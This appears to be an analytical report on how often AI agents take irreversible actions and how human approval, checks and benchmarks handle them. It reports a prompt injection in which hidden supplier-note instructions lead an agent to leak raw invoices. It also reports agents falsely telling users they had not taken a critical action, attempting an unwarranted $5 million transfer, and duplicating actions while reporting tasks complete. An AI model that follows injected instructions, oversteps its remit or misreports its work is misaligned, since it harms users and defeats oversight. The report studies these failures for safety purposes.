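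The safe size of a batch depends on the harm from one bad step. Every step in a batch may share the same fault, so the batch should be no larger than the acceptable total loss divided by the loss per step. A laboratory willing to waste $50 of mixture at 3 cents a well can approve about 1,700 wells. A company willing to lose the same $50 can't let its chatbot make even one unchecked promise that might cost $650. Batch size plays the same role as the retraining delay k in Christiano's low-stakes setting.

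### What a reviewer catches

A final step may look harmless on its own. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can detect the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

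In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
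| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from rearranging that information could be due to chance. Real reviewers would probably do worse, since normally far fewer than half of requests are bad, and people pay less attention when almost everything is fine.

Many users stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic regard fatigue from repeated prompts as a core weakness of requiring approval for each action. *Let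 the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving out of habit or pressure to finish rather than because they trust the agent more. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that an agent no longer needs checking.

An obvious remedy is for agents to ask for approval only before actions that nobody can fully undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, applied roughly this rule to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary simulated tasks and found that agents would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run. At 39 seconds per approval, each run would take about a minute of a person's time.

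Somebody first has to decide which actions belong on the list, and this is hard. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools. Hints supplied by the tools' developers implied a different label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched, and most of the others were more cautious. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might already have seen the change and who could reverse it. Even an exact undo can do damage. In one of their experiments, deleting a database table an agent had created also erased a row somebody else had since added.

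### Does irreversible work resist automation?

Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that some tasks done entirely on computers will resist reliable automation. *Metis* is a Greek word for practical knowledge that depends on context. Li's examples include planning cancer treatment and sentencing criminals. The obstacle in each is human institutions, which a larger model doesn't change.

Li identifies five lasting properties of such tasks: consequences that can't be undone, dependence on relationships such as trust, rules whose meaning people dispute, opponents who adapt, and the need for a particular person to answer for the result. A task can have only one of these properties, but Li expects the most resistant tasks to have at least three.

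Li's argument about irreversibility starts from the theories of Arrow and Fisher and of Dixit and Pindyck. Li argues that AI systems commit too early because they maximise expected value, which undervalues the freedom to change course later. But the value of waiting is itself an expected value, and a system can calculate it just as it calculates the value of acting at once. A system commits too early if its designers leave waiting out of its options, and they can correct that.

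Software also already does a great deal of irreversible work. Waymo's cars turn across traffic, GPT-5 designed experiments that used up thousands of wells at Ginkgo, programs made the trades in Quoine v. B2C2, and screening software rejects applicants. The trades and rejections are direct counterexamples to Li's theory, but the cars and wells are not, because the theory covers only digital tasks.

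Li classes high-frequency trading as work that AI does reliably. Li's chart of tasks and properties leaves the row for high-frequency trading blank, even under irreversibility, but elsewhere Li gives a 500-million-dollar algorithmic trade as a case of pure irreversibility. The two examples are consistent if what matters is how much a single trade can lose. Losses from many small trades can still add up. Li recounts that in 2012 a dormant algorithm restarted at the trading firm Knight Capital and lost 460 million dollars in 45 minutes, about 10 million a minute, before someone stopped it.

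Rejected job applicants are a harder case for Li's theory. Li rates university admissions high on all five properties, and hiring is similar, yet employers let software make most of the rejections. Li could answer that the software does this badly, and may be right, but then the theory is about which tasks software does well and doesn't predict which ones companies will hand over.

Li's best reply is that societies rarely tolerate irreversible actions without a named party who is responsible for them. A computer can easily complete a simple tax return, for example, but a person has to sign it under penalty of perjury. The court cases partly support this, since judges held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot and Quoine for reversing the trades. But in both cases the responsible party was a company that answered for the outcome afterwards, and nobody had to approve the chatbot's message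 or the trades in advance.

Li also wants a specific person to make the decision, not merely supervise it. Where the law requires this, as when a compliance officer must certify a bank's lending product, the task stays with a person however capable the software becomes, at least until the law changes. Elsewhere, accountability mainly determines who pays for a loss, which gives companies a reason to take care but helps the victim less when money can't make up for the loss.

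Li also doubts that approval by a person gives real control, because reviewers tend to accept what an AI recommends. The finding that people approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests after reading a short description fits this view. But that share fell by more than half when they had better information, and Li reports that oncologists rejected up to half of the treatment recommendations from IBM's Watson for Oncology. Those doctors knew the patients and could have chosen a treatment without the software, which is rarely true of someone approving an agent's request.

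### Whether agents recognise an irreversible step

Reviewers would have less to do if agents stopped when they should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this, using 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do as the user asks. The other is almost identical, but a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, means the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

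The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of pairs, and the average was 45.7 per cent. The models correctly handled 81 per cent of the tasks where they should act but only 59 per cent of those where they shouldn't. All 17 are older than the leading models of late 2026.

The models were about as cautious when a task could have lasting effects as when it could not. They refused or asked in 63 per cent of cases when the task would change something and in 62 per cent when it only required a report. The comparison groups reversible changes with permanent ones, so it can't show whether the models distinguish between them.

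Agents often went wrong by acting in the wrong order. Seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 98 runs, an agent took the critical action and then told the user it hadn't. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

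*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) attributes such behaviour partly to how developers score agents. In WebArena, a widely used test of web browsing, an agent that guesses correctly gets full marks, while one that takes extra turns to verify something may reach the step limit and get no credit.

An agent also needs some sign of a problem. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 requests, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The tool's description labelled the action as permanent. In most versions, two records matched the request, and the researchers varied how much the search results showed about the second record. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

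| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matching records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

When the search gave a count of two, the newest models always opened the second record. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 described both reservations, said it couldn't undo a cancellation and asked which one the user meant. Recent models can therefore recognise an irreversible step and pause before it, at least in a short task with a clear warning. The results in the last row of the table are due more to the search tool than to the models, which had no reason to suspect a second record.

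Zhao and colleagues also told 13 of the earlier agents that they could undo the action at any time, and gave them a tool to do so. Agents that had held back now acted more often. In one variant, where the request began with an unambiguous record and then added the ambiguous one, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. Taking more risks with a reversible action is reasonable, but being able to undo it only helps if the user learns that it may need undoing. When the search had shown a count of two, 11 of the 12 agents that acted mentioned the other record in at most half of those runs. Qwen3.5-27B did mention it in 63 per cent of the runs where it had acted permanently, when the user could no longer do anything about it. The researchers did not repeat this test with the newest models.

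### A check in the middle of a sequence

Even when an agent works well, companies have a financial reason to avoid interrupting it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. If AI performs several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result, and the AI repeats the whole chain until that result is good. A human step in the middle ends the chain and adds another check.

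Suppose an AI has to perform ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, and a person takes 4 minutes to check a result. The whole chain succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, so if the AI tries again after each failure, checking takes an average of 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7 minutes. Adding a check after the fifth step raises the average to about 10.3 minutes. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, the extra check would reduce the average from 37 minutes to 24, because it catches failures before the AI builds on them. Companies therefore gain more from removing checks in the middle as AI becomes more reliable.

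There is some evidence that companies and workers already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use Claude with the tasks listed in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Tasks done with AI came in longer runs than chance would produce, though the average run was only 1.45 tasks. After allowing for differences between types of work, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task next to it was too. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model supply it. Something other than chaining could also have caused the clustering.

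The model assumes that a failed attempt does no harm beyond the time spent checking it, which isn't true of irreversible steps. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, the company gives AI a chain of three steps, including one at which AI succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, because stopping for a person would take longer. The chain needs about four attempts on average. If the steps only produce drafts, the company throws about three of them away, but if one step sends an email, the customer gets about four emails.

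A check just before the irreversible step prevents this. In the ten-step example, the first five steps contain an error 23 per cent of the time on the first attempt. If the sixth step is irreversible and a reviewer's time costs a dollar a minute, the extra 3.7 minutes are worthwhile if acting on such an error would cost more than about 16 dollars. Moving the irreversible step to the end, where the company would check the work anyway, is even better if the check comes before the action takes effect.

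When a job involves repeated irreversible steps, they can't all be moved to the end, but software can check each one without waiting for a person. Zhao and colleagues tested such a check in a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then made the search withhold both accounts until the user gave a matching street address. With this check, the earlier agents never changed the wrong account, and they completed as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode.

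General-purpose checks are less precise. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested one that pauses an agent when information, confirmation or permission is missing. Across 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions, and 75 to 92 per cent of the authorised scenarios remained usable. An agent that takes hundreds of irreversible steps would still need a limit on total harm, because a check that misses one hazardous action in ten will eventually let one through.

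## How many agent actions are irreversible today

Irreversible steps appear to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the best available count, puts them at 0.8 per cent of tool calls.

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 through its public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their products. Claude then classified each call by type of action, using the surrounding instructions and conversation as context.

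| Claude's judgement | Share of tool calls | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| The action appears irreversible | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% | 729,000 |
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard | 80% | 799,000 |

The safeguards include restricted permissions and requirements for human approval, so the last two rows overlap.

### What counted as irreversible

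Anthropic defines irreversible actions precisely in an appendix, but its example, sending an email to a customer, shows that the category isn't limited to permanent losses. Zhai and colleagues would class the same email as compensable.

The result depends heavily on where one draws this line. Waghmare and Sufi marked 333 of their 536 tools (62.1 per cent) as having no effect on the outside world and 115 (21.5 per cent) as irreversible. Those 115 are more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These are shares of the tools on offer, not of the calls agents make, and agents may read files thousands of times for each message they send. The labels are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample, the number marked irreversible rose from 34 to 65.

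A tool's label can also miss what a particular call does. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office systems, separates damage that the available tools can't undo, such as a deletion or a message to an outsider, from acts that no tool could undo. In its main test, an agent has to wait for a board's approval before an irreversible change to a computer system. The tool that records the change may look harmless because the record can be edited, but editing it doesn't reverse a change that engineers have already made.

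Anthropic's method has an advantage here because Claude judged each call in context instead of by the tool's name. But the context often lacks the relevant fact. If an agent deletes a file, for example, the conversation may not show whether the company has a backup.

Small labelling errors also matter when a category is this rare. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5 per cent of the reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would be mistakes. If it missed half of the irreversible calls and made no other errors, the true share would be 1.6 per cent. The 0.8 per cent figure is good evidence that irreversible calls are uncommon, but it is too imprecise to rule out a share of, say, 0.4 or 2 per cent.

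### Whose calls, and for what

The sample covers only Anthropic's customers, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. No other field made up more than a few per cent. Programmers can undo much of their work, so the share of irreversible actions is probably higher in other fields. If it was 0.2 per cent in software, for example, it would have to be about 1.4 per cent in everything else for the average to be 0.8 per cent. If software later fell to a quarter of all calls and neither rate changed, the average would rise to 1.1 per cent.

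Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. Many of the riskiest calls looked like security tests, and it couldn't determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. An email to an invented customer in a test is harmless, so some of the 8,000 calls probably had no lasting effect.

Claude also scored the risk of each call from 1 to 10. A group of calls that moved metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories averaged 4.8, and a group that traded cryptocurrency for profit without supervision averaged 2.2. Cryptocurrency payments are among the hardest to reverse, so a low risk score doesn't mean someone can undo the action.

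### Whether a person was watching

The figure of 73 per cent covers all calls. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the irreversible calls involved a person, and it could be nearly all or very few. If people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in other calls, about 2,200 calls in the sample would have been both irreversible and unsupervised.

The number of unsupervised calls is probably higher than reported. Anthropic's staff checked Claude's judgements and found that it was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but that it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. For instance, a conversation may contain a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's output later, and Anthropic can't see those reviews.

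People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also approve fewer actions individually. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving each action to monitoring the agent's work.

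Monitoring works well for code, because a user who notices a mistake after ten minutes can usually restore the earlier version. But it works badly for email, because the message has already arrived by the time the user sees that the agent sent it. A person monitoring an agent therefore needs to approve its irreversible steps, or at least have time to cancel them.

Some users take irreversible steps themselves. In about 7 per cent of interruptions, the user wanted to take over the next part, such as testing or deploying the program. If an agent drafts a letter and a person sends it, the log contains only reversible calls, even though the work ended in an irreversible step. The 0.8 per cent figure counts only agents' own actions, so it understates how often their work leads to something irreversible.

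### From calls to tasks

If one call in 125 is irreversible, more than one task in 125 may depend on an irreversible step, because a task can take many calls. When an agent makes 49 calls to prepare an invoice and one to send it, the task depends on an irreversible step even though only 2 per cent of the calls are irreversible.

Suppose every task takes 50 calls and no task has more than one irreversible call. A thousand tasks would take 50,000 calls, of which 0.8 per cent, or 400, would be irreversible. Each would belong to a different task, so 40 per cent of tasks would include an irreversible call. At 10 calls per task, the share would be 8 per cent. If tasks averaged more than 125 calls, the share would exceed 100 per cent, so some tasks would have to include more than one irreversible call. The assumption may well fail before that point.

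The share of tasks with an irreversible step equals the share of calls that are irreversible, times the average number of calls per task, divided by the average number of irreversible calls in tasks that have at least one. The table shows the result for three ways the irreversible calls might be spread across tasks.

| Calls per task | No more than one per task | Spread at random | Five in each task that has any |
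|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| 200 | Impossible | 80% | 32% |

How irreversible calls are spread across tasks matters as much as how long the tasks are. An agent that sends a newsletter to 500 customers one at a time makes 500 irreversible calls in a single task. Agents can also repeat an action by mistake. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested what agents do when a fault leaves it unclear whether an action went through. GPT-6 Sol duplicated the action in 20 per cent of such cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 23 per cent. The agents were no more careful with emails and comments than with actions they could undo. In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so the user would have had little reason to check for one.

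The number of calls per task also has to be an average, which can be very different from the number in a typical task. For example, 90 out of 100 tasks might be short customer enquiries with five calls each, one of which sends a reply that can't be undone. The other 10 might be long programming jobs with 1,080 calls each, none of them irreversible. The 100 tasks would take 11,250 calls, and the 90 replies would be 0.8 per cent of those. Multiplying 0.8 per cent by the five calls in a typical task would suggest that 4 per cent of tasks include an irreversible step, when 90 per cent do. Anthropic similarly warns that sampling individual calls gives extra weight to work with long sequences of calls, such as repeated file edits.

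Anthropic can't link the calls on its public API into tasks, so nobody can do this conversion properly with its data. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical session had about four turns of about 10 actions each, or roughly 40 actions. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, up to 32 per cent of sessions would include one. That is probably too high for Claude Code, because the 0.8 per cent comes from a broader mix of work. The estimate is also for sessions rather than tasks, and Lee, Cheon and Kim point out in *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) that one task may take several sessions and one session may cover several tasks.

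Records of real use confirm that a rare type of call can affect many tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected 1,996,558 tool calls from people's work with coding agents. The call that submits a plan for the user's approval made up 0.1 per cent of them, but it was the last call in 14.7 per cent of the turns that ended naturally. The most common last calls included commands that save a set of changes or upload it to a shared site. A save is easy to undo on one's own computer, but after an upload, colleagues may already have copied the changes. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that an automatic reviewer in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted at least once.

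The simulated tasks that Waghmare and Sufi replayed allow a more direct comparison, although with a much broader category. Their rule of asking before anything the agent can't fully undo, which also covers some possible data leaks, applied to about 22 per cent of the 8,761 calls. Runs averaged only about seven calls, but the rule applied at least once in 651 of the 770 runs that had succeeded, or 85 per cent. It applied to an average of 1.6 calls per run, so some runs had more than one such call. These tasks came from tests designed to make agents change things, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

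### Why "action" is a broader category

Anthropic's count covers only one company's models. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) instead counts the tools that developers have published for any company's agents. Most of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A developer publishes one or more tools as an MCP server. Stein found 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

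Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted each tool into one of three categories. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning classified samples without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it on 81 per cent.

| Category | What the tools do | Examples | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Find and read data | Internet search, database queries | 50.6% | 31.7% |
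| Reasoning | Analyse data or ideas | Calculators, planning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Change something outside the agent | Editing files, sending emails, controlling a browser | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Stein estimated tool use from downloads and found that action tools rose from 27 per cent of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. These figures don't measure how much of what agents do is irreversible, because an action tool is any tool that changes something, including one that creates a file the agent can delete a second later. Tools that run code or log in to a website also count.

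Tools that control a browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the increase, and their use is especially hard to interpret because a mouse click can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. Both count as action in Stein's categories, and only a record of what the agent clicked could distinguish them.

Download counts also don't show how often tools are called, since someone may download a server once and use it a thousand times, or never. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has one tool for reading a page and nine for actions such as clicking and typing, each download counts as one use of a perception tool and nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads. A few popular servers can therefore change the total substantially. On one of the two registries that supplied the figures,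 13 servers accounted for 79 per cent of all downloads.

The rise from 27 to 65 per cent shows that developers increasingly give agents the means to change things, but not how often agents then do something irreversible. Stein suggests that future work should classify actions by how reversible they are.

### Stakes and payment tools

Stein estimated how much harm an action tool could do by matching each tool to a task in O\*NET and then to the occupation that performs it. O\*NET asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Stein treated occupations that score below 50 out of 100 as low-stakes, those from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes and those above 75 as high-stakes.

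Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. But each tool's score is based on the occupation it supports, so a tool that processes medical images gets a high score because doctors make serious decisions, even though the tool can't prescribe anything. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations typically help with their less serious tasks. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone could undo the result.

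Finance was the main exception, with many more action tools than expected for its stakes. The number of MCP servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also reports a trend towards tools that pay directly in cryptocurrency.

Payment servers grew about as fast as agent tools in general. The total number of published tools rose from about 4,900 to 177,000 over the same period, a 36-fold increase. These figures therefore give little reason to think that payments are becoming a larger part of what agents can do. They also don't show how much money agents have moved, because a published payment server may have no users or may handle millions of purchases.

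### Whether the share is rising

Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent comes from a single measurement, and neither Anthropic nor any other provider appears to have published another to compare it with. It is therefore unknown whether the share of irreversible actions is rising or falling, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

People are using agents for a wider range of work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. Operating software, which includes deploying it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. The increase in operating software probably adds irreversible steps, because a faulty program that has been deployed can affect customers before anyone withdraws it. Writing and data analysis mostly produce drafts and reports, which remain reversible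 until someone sends or publishes them.

Longer tasks, by contrast, lower the share of calls that are irreversible. Suppose an agent used to make 30 calls to prepare and send a proposal and now makes 100 because it does more research. Only the call that sends the proposal is irreversible, so the irreversible share falls from 3.3 to 1 per cent. The share of calls can therefore fall while the share of tasks that include an irreversible step stays the same or even rises.

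Agents almost certainly take more irreversible actions in total than they used to, whether or not their share of all actions has fallen. Monthly downloads of the servers that Stein tracked rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026. Even if use grew only tenfold and the irreversible share halved, agents would be taking five times as many irreversible actions as before.

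To measure the trend, a provider would have to apply the same definition to new samples at regular intervals and report the results for each type of work. It would also have to group calls by task and count how many tasks include at least one irreversible call. Anthropic could start with Claude Code, where it can already follow whole sessions, although irreversible steps are probably least common in coding.

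## How much of the economy's work needs an irreversible step

Nobody appears to have counted how much of the economy's work needs an irreversible step. Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent covers only agents' tool calls. Researchers have measured related things, such as how serious mistakes are in different occupations and how many jobs people can do from home. These measures are easy to misread, partly because "how much" can refer to tasks, value or time.

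### Tasks, value and time

The task share is the percentage of tasks that include an irreversible step. The value share is the percentage of all work's value that would be lost if nobody took irreversible steps. The time share is the percentage of working time that people spend taking these steps.

Suppose a consultant does ten tasks in a 40-hour week, each lasting four hours. Six of them end with the consultant emailing a report to a client, which takes two minutes each time. Clients pay 9,000 dollars for the six reports, and the other four tasks are worth a total of 1,000 dollars to the firm. The task share is then 60 per cent, the value share 90 per cent and the time share 0.5 per cent.

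The time share and the value share can each mislead when reported alone. Irreversible steps take little of the consultant's time, but the consultant would earn almost nothing without them. An AI system could still do much of the useful work without being allowed to take those steps. It could write all six reports and leave the consultant to send them. If the consultant spent 20 minutes checking each report first, the six reports would take 2 hours and 12 minutes of the consultant's time instead of 24 hours.

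The value share is the hardest of these to interpret. It measures how much value would be lost without a step, which is different from what the step contributes by itself. Clients wouldn't pay for six blank pages either, so writing the reports also has a value share of 90 per cent. The value shares of different steps can therefore add up to more than 100 per cent.

The task share is most useful for predicting how often an agent that does whole tasks will reach an irreversible step. The time share indicates how much work people would keep if they took every such step themselves, not counting any time for checking. The value share matters most when considering a rule to block these steps altogether.

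### How serious a mistake would be

The O\*NET database of occupations includes a question, "Consequence of Error", that seems closely related to irreversible action. According to O\*NET OnLine's *Software Developers*, it asks how serious the result would usually be if the worker "made a mistake that was not easily correctable". Workers answer on a scale from 1 (not serious at all) to 5 (extremely serious).

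Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a page on a website that reorganises O\*NET's data, gives an average of 3.03 across 894 occupations. These have the highest and lowest scores:

| Highest | Score | Lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine physicians | 4.97 | Short-term substitute teachers | 1.33 |
| Emergency medicine physicians | 4.93 | Tutors | 1.38 |
| Ophthalmologists | 4.91 | Bartenders | 1.42 |
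| Construction equipment operators | 4.86 | Directors of religious activities and education | 1.44 |
| Critical care nurses | 4.85 | University mathematics teachers | 1.44 |

Workers answer the question assuming that a mistake is hard to correct, so their answers don't show how often they could make such a mistake. An occupation with one irreversible step a year can score as high as one with a hundred a day. The question comes closer to measuring the most that a single decision can matter (ρ in Christiano's low-stakes setting) than to measuring any of the three shares.

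Some occupations with low scores do irreversible work all day. Gem and diamond workers score 1.49, although they can't rejoin a stone split in the wrong place. Manicurists score 1.69, although they can't reattach what they trim from a nail. Biological technicians use up samples but score only 2.7, according to Singulariki's *Biological Technicians*.

A job can also score high without requiring an irreversible action. Power distributors and dispatchers, who control the flow of electricity through the grid, score 4.74. If they cut the power by mistake, they can often restore it, but a hospital may have lost electricity in the meantime.

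Workers in different occupations may also use the scale differently. Motorcycle mechanics score 4.61, slightly more than anaesthetists at 4.53. A badly fitted brake can kill a rider, but mechanics' uncorrected mistakes are probably not usually worse than anaesthetists'.

The average of 3.03 also gives every occupation equal weight, however many people work in it, so it doesn't describe the typical worker. About half of the occupations (438 of 894) score 3 or more. The item is most useful for finding occupations where one bad irreversible step could do great harm.

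### An index that caps automation by risk

In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) estimate how far AI can take over each occupation when mistakes have serious consequences. They start from O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", such as examining a crime scene to obtain evidence. These activities are smaller than tasks.

Four language models gave each activity a technical score and a risk score. The technical score runs from 0, where a person has to be involved, to 3, where a language model can do the activity without other tools. The risk score runs from 1 to 5 and depends on what would happen if the AI failed. A fixed rule turns the two scores into an automation score between 0 and 1. The automation score can't exceed a cap set by the risk score, however high the technical score is.

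| Risk level | Example given to the models | Highest automation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A document with typing errors that are easy to fix | 1.0 |
| 2 | An incorrect internal email | 1.0 |
| 3 | The loss of a single client | 0.7 |
| 4 | Legal action or a severe reputation crisis | 0.3 |
| 5 | A danger to human life, or bankruptcy | 0 |

Gao and Huang give each task the score of its lowest-scoring activity, reasoning that one critical failure can destroy the value of everything else. A task with four activities that score 1.0 and one that scores 0 therefore gets a 0, though the average is 0.8. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on the tasks that O\*NET rates as more important.

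Of the 923 occupations, 41 (4.4 per cent) score 0.6 or more. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71, closely followed by editors. Another 408 occupations score between 0.3 and 0.6, and the remaining 474 (51.4 per cent) score below 0.3. Oral surgeons, floor sanders and dishwashers all score 0.

The risk score measures harm rather than irreversibility, so it doesn't show that half of all occupations depend on irreversible steps. For example, an incorrect internal email is at level 2, although it can't be taken back once people have read it. Level 5 includes the loss of a licence, which a regulator can sometimes restore.

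A low automation score often has little to do with risk. An activity gets a 0 if its risk is 5, but also if its technical score is 0, which the models were instructed to give to complex physical work. Dishwashers probably score 0 because their work is physical, since a badly washed plate can be washed again. The technical score isn't purely technical, because the models were also instructed to give a 0 to critical moral and legal decisions.

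Gao and Huang also built the zero at level 5 into the rule as an assumption, so their finding that AI can't take over the most dangerous work follows from that assumption. Driverless cars already do work in which a failure can kill someone. Cars may fall outside the index, since Gao and Huang focus mainly on language models and the agents built on them. But one of their reasons for the zero is that AI can't handle unstructured physical work safely, and that reason would apply to cars too.

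The researchers tested how much the results depend on the caps by trying a looser and a stricter version. The ranking of occupations hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 (1 would mean an identical order). But they don't describe a version that relaxes the zero at level 5. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the scores are right, since every occupation's score could be too low by a similar amount.

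The risk scores are uncertain as well. Thirty-one professionals checked a sample of 100 activities. Their technical scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the models' scores, but for the risk scores the correlation was only 0.57 among the technologists and 0.53 among the managers and other risk specialists. On the activities where the models disagreed most with one another, they gave an average risk of 2.51, while the managers' group gave 2.86. Gao and Huang kept the models' scores because they thought the caps already allowed for the managers' caution. A small disagreement can have a large effect near the top of the scale, where moving from level 4 to level 5 lowers the cap from 0.3 to 0.

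Scoring a task by its lowest-scoring activity makes sense for deciding whether AI can do the whole task alone, but is much less suitable for estimating how much of the work AI can do. If a lawyer spends ten hours drafting a contract and one minute signing it, and signing scores 0, the whole task scores 0 even if an AI could do all the drafting. Gao and Huang recognise that people and AI would share such a task, but the score doesn't show how they would divide the time.

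Their list of 2,087 activities would still be a good starting point for a real count. Someone could score each activity by whether anyone can undo it and how difficult or expensive that would be, separately from how much harm a failure would do.

### Physical work and work from home

Physical work seems likely to be irreversible, because it changes materials and bodies. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages. The other 63 per cent therefore require workers to be in a particular place for at least some of their work.

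Dingel and Neiman also used O\*NET. They ruled out home working for an occupation if its workers' answers made it implausible, for example if most of them worked outdoors every day or hardly ever used email. They were studying the effects of social distancing during the pandemic and did not consider irreversibility when classifying occupations.

The 63 per cent of jobs that can't be done entirely from home is neither a minimum nor a maximum for irreversible work. Some on-site mistakes are easy to reverse, such as putting a box on the wrong warehouse shelf, and some remote work is hard to reverse, such as rejecting job applicants. Singulariki's *Human Resources Specialists* reports that Dingel and Neiman class recruiting as a job that can be done from home. They put biological technicians in the other group, although those technicians' tasks include entering data and writing reports.

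Irreversible steps probably take up a larger share of working time in physical work than in office work. In office work, the irreversible step is often a click after several hours of preparation. A cook, a hairdresser or a bricklayer spends much of the day making changes that are hard to undo. The share depends on the occupation, and counting the jobs that people can do from home doesn't help to measure it.

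### What GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out

Benchmarks of economically valuable work use real tasks, but that doesn't necessarily make them a more direct measure of how much work needs an irreversible step. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which experienced professionals wrote from their own work. Other professionals compare an AI's finished file, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, with one made by a person, without knowing which is which.

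Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index in the same year. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

Both benchmarks grade only the finished file. Suppose graders prefer a model's request for bids to a purchasing agent's. Nobody sends it to suppliers, so the grade can't reflect that three of them would have misread it and quoted for the wrong part. In the consultant's example, a model could get full marks by matching all six reports, without sending any of them. Preparing the reports takes up about 99 per cent of the 24 hours the consultant spends on those six tasks.

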